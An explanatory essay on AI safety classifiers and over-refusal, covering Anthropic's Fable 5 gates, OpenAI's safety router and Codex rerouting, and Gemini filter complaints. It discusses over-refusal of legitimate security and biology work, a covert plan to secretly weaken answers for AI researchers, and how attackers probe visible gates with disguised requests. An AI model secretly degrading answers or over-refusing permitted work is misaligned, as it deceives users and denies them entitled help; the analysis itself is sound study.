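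Outsiders can also check the size of the change, because seconds0 published all 120 questions from the June test, 43 of which the gate blocked. If an 85% cut applied evenly, the updated gate would still block about six of those 43. The cut probably isn't even, and the virology questions are the most likely to stay blocked. But if 30 were still blocked, Anthropic would need to explain why.

Counting blocks doesn't show whether the classifier became more accurate. In the invented example below, 10,000 people ask about biology, and 100 of their requests are ones the developer actually wants to stop.

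| | Blocked, of the 100 it should stop | Blocked, of the 9,900 others | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 99 | 9,000 | 9,099 |
| After good retraining | 98 | 1,267 | 1,365 |
| After only raising the threshold | 60 | 1,305 | 1,365 |

Both changes cut total blocks by 85% and would please users equally, but the retrained classifier misses two of the requests it should stop, while the other misses 40. If a developer reports only the fall in blocks, readers can't tell which row it describes.

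Anthropic has published very little about what its biology classifier misses. It says it verified that the new, narrower classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no figure. LatchBio's September finding that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long biology tasks is useful outside support, since it shows that the classifier still stops professional research. But LatchBio wasn't trying to disguise its requests, as an attacker would.

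The evidence on security is better. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful examples, meaning that they flagged essentially all of them. Anthropic also sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

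The July rule already treated defensive coding as benign, so the security gate was never supposed to block it. The drop in those blocks, together with a near-perfect catch rate, is fairly good evidence that the gate became more accurate and not just more permissive.

There are still reasons for caution. A test in which the gate catches everything is too easy to reveal a small loss. The language model that sorted the sessions may also have left out the awkward ones, where a classifier is most likely to go wrong. In a related test on finding software flaws, Anthropic sampled traffic that its own monitoring probes had picked up, so the results could not include requests the probes missed.

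There is less public evidence on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Pogorelec reports that the safeguards still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, which is close to the September policy. The latest drop in blocks is therefore probably due more to a change in the detector or threshold than to a new rule. Anthropic is right to address robustness, but its claim that the safeguards are as robust as before needs a catch rate to support it.

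### The case that the breadth is the fault

Many critics would accept most of this but still object that a developer admits fault by saying it deliberately chose a rule that stops thousands of harmless requests.

Katie Moussouris has made this argument most forcefully for computer security. She runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for her opinion on the research that led to the export controls, and that she concluded Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk.

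Her main objection concerns fixing code. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that defenders should be able to give an AI a file and have it fix the bugs, explain its reasons and write tests for the fixes. She calls this the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. But the model has to understand a flaw to fix it, and an attacker wants that same understanding. She therefore thinks nobody can remove the dangerous ability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs". Willison (2026), in a post with the same title that links to hers, agrees and adds that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

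When Fable 5 came back in July with the stricter classifier, Moussouris said that her warning had come true. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that routine coding and debugging, where Anthropic expected the extra false alarms, "is the daily work of defense". She wants to remove only the gates most likely to hinder defenders. In her view, attackers will use foreign or freely downloadable models, while most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

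Part of her complaint is about accuracy, and Anthropic agrees with that part. Its July list classes secure coding and the repair of known flaws as benign. They disagree about whether a filter can stop people from finding flaws without also hindering those who repair them.

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, and it favours Moussouris. The Fable 5.1 system card credits the "revised safeguards policy", which stopped forbidding searches for flaws in source code, with reducing false positives on benign work such as secure coding and patching. Finding a flaw and fixing it are parts of the same job, so a classifier that has to forbid one and permit the other will often make mistakes. A rule can therefore cause errors that look like the detector's fault, and a critic who blames the detector for them is only partly right.

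Her point about other models is harder to assess. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the gate, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If so, an attacker who has to use another model is at a disadvantage. Moussouris expects many other systems to match it within months, in which case the gate gives defenders only those months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether defenders can use the time, and she would say that the gate prevents them from using it.

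Anthropic and its critics also compare Fable 5's broad biology gate with different alternatives. Anthropic compares it with holding the model back, which it says would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By that comparison the gate looks generous, since everyone outside biology got the model sooner and biologists still got an answer from Opus. Critics compare it with a release under a narrower gate. Both comparisons can be correct. Anthropic had a narrower biology gate from its earlier models but had decided it was no longer safe enough, so the dispute is over whether that decision was right.

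The decision can be written as an inequality. Extra breadth is worth having if

reduction in the chance of a disaster × damage from the disaster > harmless requests blocked × average cost of a block

Suppose a broader rule blocks ten million more harmless requests at an average cost of $2 each, or $20 million in all, and the attack it guards against would do $20 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that attack by at least 0.1 percentage points. A biological weapon could do far more damage, so a much smaller reduction would be enough. This is essentially Anthropic's argument for its launch policy. Moussouris argues that $2 is far too low for computer security. When a rule slows down someone who is repairing a hospital's software, the harm may include a break-in that the repair would have prevented. Neither she nor Anthropic has estimated the reduction in risk,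 and it can't be calculated from a collection of blocked prompts.

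## How developers answer the complaints

Anthropic reversed one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the launch. The safeguard was meant to limit, without users noticing, how much the model helped with frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models. Anthropic announced the limit in the system card of June 9, 2026. Its examples of such work were pipelines for the first stage of training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips.

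*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them to a weaker model, as it did with biology, and Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a model by adjusting only a small number of weights. Later in the passage, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

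Critics reacted within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who raised two objections. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected to the secrecy, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the policy itself, because Anthropic would keep using its top model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

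Lambert's Interconnects essay, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, distinguishes filters that tell users when they act from a model that becomes less intelligent without notice. It describes the biology and security filters as quite sensitive and frustrating, but within Anthropic's rights because they notify users. It calls the unannounced loss of intelligence "categorically misaligned AI", and asks why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests.

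Anthropic then did almost exactly that. It told reporters "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. This answered the objection to secrecy but kept the policy itself in place. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

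Anthropic apologized for making the "wrong tradeoff" when it hid a safeguard. It didn't concede that the safeguard had selected the wrong requests or explain how the safeguard selected them, so the apology is easy to misquote in an argument about keyword filters.

### Why a hidden check can be narrower

Anthropic defended the secrecy in a statement that Willison reproduces. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", it said, so the company could launch quickly with very few false positives.

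An example with invented numbers shows why this could be true. Suppose an attacker disguises a request in 20 ways, and a gate has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. With a visible gate, the attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one disguise that works (1 − 0.9^20), and knows which one it was. To hold that chance to about 10%, the developer would have to catch 99.5% of disguises (1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095). That requires a much lower threshold, which also blocks more harmless requests. With a hidden gate, the attacker gets 20 answers, about two of them at full strength, and isn't told which.

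The advantage shrinks if the attacker can judge the answers. An engineer who asks for code to train a model can run the code and see how well it works, and this safeguard was aimed at skilled engineers.

Outsiders can't check how accurate a filter is when it acts secretly. The claim of "very few false positives" may have been accurate, but a user whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have seen only a mediocre answer, with no block to count or category to record. Hardly anyone would have complained, since people rarely report a filter they don't know has acted.

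Detecting a hidden gate by its effects takes a lot of work, whereas users can see a visible fallback the first time it happens. Suppose a hidden gate lowers the success rate on chip-design tasks from 60% to 50%. Even with an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison, a tester would need nearly 400 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

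Secrecy also makes users doubt answers that no safeguard has changed. Once they know that a developer sometimes weakens replies, they can't rule out that any poor reply about machine learning was weakened. Weakening a model may also have effects the developer doesn't intend. In the revised system card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused "repeated reasoning failures" in the model. Those prototypes led to signs of apparent distress, but the version Anthropic launched did not increase them.

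If Anthropic's argument is right, making the safeguard visible caused it to block more harmless requests. Its spokesperson's June statement included both the apology and a warning about more false positives. The company has published no before-and-after figures for this category, so outsiders can't tell whether false positives increased, or by how much.

Later models have kept safeguards that users can see. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, describes a classifier on Opus 5.5 for a small set of AI development work, such as writing low-level code for certain chips. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, which has no such classifier, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also limited certain AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2, but users see no such notice for that limit because it is part of the model.

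### Weaker answers instead of refusals

Fallback is itself an answer to complaints about refusals. In the launch post that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic called a reply from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line work, give some idea of how much better:

| Model | Score | Trials with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
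| Claude Mythos 5 (the same model without these gates) | 88.0% | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | None |

Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5 overall. If the gates affected only the 20.9% of trials that fell back, Fable 5 scored about 18 points lower on those trials (3.7 / 0.209), though part of that gap may be chance. That is a much smaller loss than scoring zero on them, which could have happened if the gates had refused outright.

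Softer blocks don't make a gate more accurate, however, and they may encourage a developer to accept a less accurate one. The total cost to harmless users is roughly the number of wrong blocks times the average cost of each. If fallback cuts the cost of a block to a fifth, the developer can block five times as many harmless requests for the same total. Anthropic's decision to launch with nearly all biology blocked makes more sense in this light, since biologists would still get an answer. (They might not always. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, which can block the request a second time.)

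OpenAI softened the main model's own refusals through a change in training, which it calls safe completions and introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned to judge mainly whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 explains why this works badly for dual-use subjects: a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In outline, the model's reward during training is

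reward = safety of the answer × helpfulness of the answer

with both factors between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how much current it takes to set off a particular firework igniter. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a wiring plan | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General principles, with advice to follow the manufacturer's data sheet | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

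In one OpenAI training method, a bare refusal gets no more reward than a dangerous answer, so the model learns to give answers that are safe and helpful. This should reduce the influence of trigger words, because an alarming word in the question no longer determines whether the model helps. OpenAI reported that the method made answers safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful overall.

It also makes over-refusal harder to measure. A tester can count refusals, but must judge whether an answer is vague because of a safety rule or because the model couldn't give a better one. Lambert's complaint about hidden weakening applies in a milder form, since the model is supposed to explain what it is withholding but may not always do so.

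OpenAI still uses separate safety checks alongside safe completions. It put classifiers around its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and kept extra checks for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, users may see a message that their request needs additional safety checks, which may take time. They can wait or retry with a faster, possibly less capable model, a choice they don't get when the switch is automatic.

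### Charging for blocked requests

Users who have accepted being blocked by mistake may still object to paying for it. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's charges depend on which classifier acted and when:

| When the block comes | What the user pays |
|---|---|
| Before any output, for biology, distillation (attempts to copy the model's reasoning) or frontier AI development | The blocked request |
| Before any output, for anything else, including cybersecurity | Nothing |
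| Partway through an answer | The input and the part of the answer produced |
| When another model then answers | That answer as well, at the other model's price |

The first row is the fee for refused requests, which Anthropic justifies as a way to disrupt coordinated attacks. Without the fee, an attacker could test thousands of disguised requests for free.

Charging for blocked requests does little to deter short probes. Interconnects gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens. At that price, 10,000 probes of 500 tokens each would cost $50. A biologist who attaches 200,000 tokens of papers and lab notes would pay $2 for a single wrong block, before any discount for cached text. The charge matters more for distillation, where someone may send a million requests, which would cost $10,000 at 1,000 tokens each.

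Anthropic exempts cybersecurity from the charge, which applies only in the categories where its false positive rates were lowest in September 2026. The cybersecurity classifier therefore produced false positives more often, at least by Anthropic's definition. Security workers who complain about accuracy can cite a billing page as evidence, although it contains no rates and no explanation of why the classifier errs.

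### Checking the user instead of the request

Trusted access programmes check the person or organisation behind a request, which a classifier reading only the text can't do:

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | People with a legitimate defensive purpose | Fewer security blocks on some Claude models |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing legitimate life sciences research | The most capable models, for internal research |
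| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals, and companies for a whole team | GPT-5.3-Codex for potentially high-risk security work |

Approved users still face limits. Opus 5.5 wasn't in Anthropic's cyber programme when the company wrote its help page, so an approved tester had to use Opus 5 or an older model. Members of OpenAI's programme must still follow the company's usage policies. Researchers who want its more permissive models need a further invitation, and for GPT-6 Cyber they must also register the internet addresses they will connect from, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

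Techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's terms. Its writer, a software engineer, asked Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer runs. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix and began work, but a safeguard stopped it. Applying for an exemption from the safeguard would have required an ID card or passport, several business days of waiting, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

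Each condition has a purpose but also creates problems for defenders. A company can't wait several days while criminals are using a newly published flaw. Handing over identity documents creates another set of records that someone could leak. Data retention lets the developer look for abuse later, but some firms have promised their own customers that no outside company will store their code. The objection to data retention may not apply to every model, because Anthropic's help page describes Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention in the same note that discusses the cyber programme.

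OpenAI's users raised similar objections. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a thread on the company's forum, one person complained about having to provide a government ID and a selfie video after "paying $2400 a year". OpenAI has conceded that its programme "may not be a good fit for everyone" and wants very few users to need it.

Vetting works best when the complaint is about policy, because an exemption is then a sensible remedy. It makes much less sense for the web developer blocked over a button's colour, who would have to prove a professional need for security work they aren't doing. techtipsy's requests include both kinds of case. Fixing a known flaw was on Anthropic's benign list in July, so that block looks like an error. The engineer also asked whether published attack code could be adapted for use against the product. That is close to exploit development, which the rule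 covers.

In the end the engineer used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. This fits Katie Moussouris's complaint that strict gates hinder defenders while other models remain available. But one flaw with a simple fix doesn't show that freely available models can do harder work.

Exemptions also give a little evidence about how a filter works. If identical text passes from a vetted account and fails from an ordinary one, the outcome depends on more than the words. This doesn't show how the filter evaluates text, because a developer could run a word list on ordinary accounts and switch it off for vetted ones.

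### When ChatGPT changed models during emotional conversations

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers accused OpenAI, largely correctly, of secretly moving their conversations to other models. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the public discovery to September 27. In tests lex-au ran the next day, prompts meant for GPT-5's automatic mode went to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

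In a September 28 reply reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router might send a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

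That answer was prompt and fairly specific, but it left users with a poor way to check which model had replied. The Decoder pointed out that the switch became obvious only to people who asked. The router chose a model for each message separately, so the question "Which model are you?" could go to a different model from the one that had answered the emotional message. A label on every reply would have avoided this problem.

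OpenAI's announcement earlier that month had described a much narrower scope, covering moments of "acute distress" rather than emotional topics. Rerouting a user who was discussing a sad film might therefore have been an error under the earlier description but not under the later one.

Turley's reply didn't explain how the router recognised an emotional topic. The router might match words such as "died" and "lonely", or it might use a trained classifier, which could recognise these topics more accurately. The four-group test would help distinguish the two if testers recorded which model answered instead of whether a prompt was blocked. One harmless pair might be "How do I list everyone in my spreadsheet who died in 1950?" and the same question with "was born". If only the first went to the safety model, and other such pairs gave the same result, the router would be relying on the word "died".

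Critics accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. The company gave itself 120 days to improve its safety routing system, implicitly conceding that the first version needed work. But without a published error rate, outsiders couldn't tell after the deadline whether the system had improved.

### Codex requests that went to GPT-5.2

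OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's internal risk scale. OpenAI used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker security skills.

On February 12 a paying user noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and posted a line from the log in *Ask HN: GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The line shows a response completed without error by a model whose name begins "gpt-5.2". This is much better evidence than an impression that answers had got worse, because the model name came from the server.

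Users got no notice partly because the rerouting started before the notices were ready. In a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI promised to add notices to all its Codex products. It later wrote in *Cyber Safety* that a test version of its command-line tool showed them and that the other products would follow within days.

OpenAI admitted on the same page that its system may flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage and no count of users rerouted by mistake. Some developers blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged people and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed. The user who posted the log reported that the rerouting came back after they had verified their identity, which was supposed to stop it.

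OpenAI's checks at that time worked mostly on accounts, which complicates any test for trigger words. Once the system had flagged an account, it might send every request to GPT-5.2, even a harmless one to rename a variable. A tester who sent all four groups of harmless prompts from such an account would find no word effect and no topic effect, because every prompt would get the same treatment. The classifier could still be reacting to keywords, since a word in an earlier message might have caused the flag. To test the words, the tester would need several unflagged accounts and would have to send each group of prompts from separate ones.

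Checking accounts also concentrates the errors on particular users. Even if the checks affect only a very small portion of OpenAI's traffic, that portion could include all the work of the people it wrongly flagged.

The company planned to move mostly to checks on single requests, which would make errors less disruptive and easier to reproduce. Later in the year, however, account history still mattered. The GPT-5.6 message about additional checks depends on the request and on "recent activity on your account". In the API, a customer can temporarily lose access to a model if suspicious activity exceeds a set level, with the error code "cyber_policy". A user who sees that code knows that a security check was triggered, but can't assume that the latest message triggered it.

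### The complaints about Gemini

Google offered much less explanation when users of its Gemini app complained in late summer 2026. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) traces the refusals to an update around August 26, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Google did not announce a change to the filters, so users had to work out for themselves whether the filters had changed.

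The article, from a site devoted to AI's faults, collects complaints from Google's forums. Users reported that Gemini blocked role-play and fiction, that a mention of blood could bring up a crisis helpline, and that a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, was treated as a "security risk". In AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, answers vanished partway through even when users set the adjustable filters to "Block none".

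The examples in The AI Downside don't establish its conclusion that the filter reacts to isolated words. A scene with blood in it is usually also about injury, so the filter may have reacted to the subject. A better test would ask how to get blood orange juice out of a shirt, and then ask the same about tangerine juice. The Markdown case hardly looks like word matching. Gemini reportedly treated the request as a prompt injection, and a document may contain sentences that look like instructions to a model. The article doesn't reproduce the document's text, so readers can't check whether it did. Answers that vanish partway suggest a check on the output that the "Block none" setting doesn't control, which could be a classifier or a word list.

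The statistics need care as well. The AI Downside cites the app-tracking site MWM for a fall in Gemini's Play Store rating from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. If these were plain averages over all reviews, and every new review gave one star, the new reviews would have to number 28% of all the earlier ones:

(4.66 − 3.86) / (3.86 − 1) ≈ 0.28

That is hard to believe for a very popular app within two weeks. The lower figure more likely reflects mainly recent reviews. It would still be a sign of real annoyance, but people also leave bad reviews because of slow answers or a new design.

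The strongest-sounding evidence is a user's report of 26 tests, which found that Gemini blocked harmless character descriptions while letting explicit images through. The article dates this report to August 9 in one place and September 9 in another. If August 9 is right, the tests came before the update, so they can't show what it changed. September 9 is the day after the article was published. Whatever the date, several explanations would fit the pattern of errors, including a strict text classifier alongside a weak image classifier.

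Google's silence about the filters doesn't make the keyword theory more likely. A company may say nothing because the accusation is true, because it is false, or because details would help people get round the filter. But the silence leaves users without the basic facts that Anthropic and OpenAI eventually supplied, such as which subjects the filters cover and whether anything changed on the day in question. Critics can partly make up for this by saving exact prompts and results, which would be better evidence than the Play Store rating.

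### What an apology admits

Developers' apologies usually concede that a filter blocked too much, but this doesn't establish how the filter works, although critics often take it as confirmation of keyword matching. Word lists and classifiers both produce false positives, and a company would apologise for either in much the same words. OpenAI's vague statement about "David Mayer" is an example.

Anthropic admitted inaccuracy in its warnings about more false positives, and it admitted to a deliberately broad policy in its August statement about biology. It did not admit to keyword matching in either case.

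A user who wants to know which mechanism acted on a request has to ask the developer. With a request ID, the developer could check whether the request fell within its rule, which classifier acted, whether the account's history contributed, and whether any fixed list of words or patterns took part. The developer has a good reason not to publish the list or the threshold, since attackers would use them. Saying only whether a list took part would reveal much less, and a "yes" would prove the accusation for that request.
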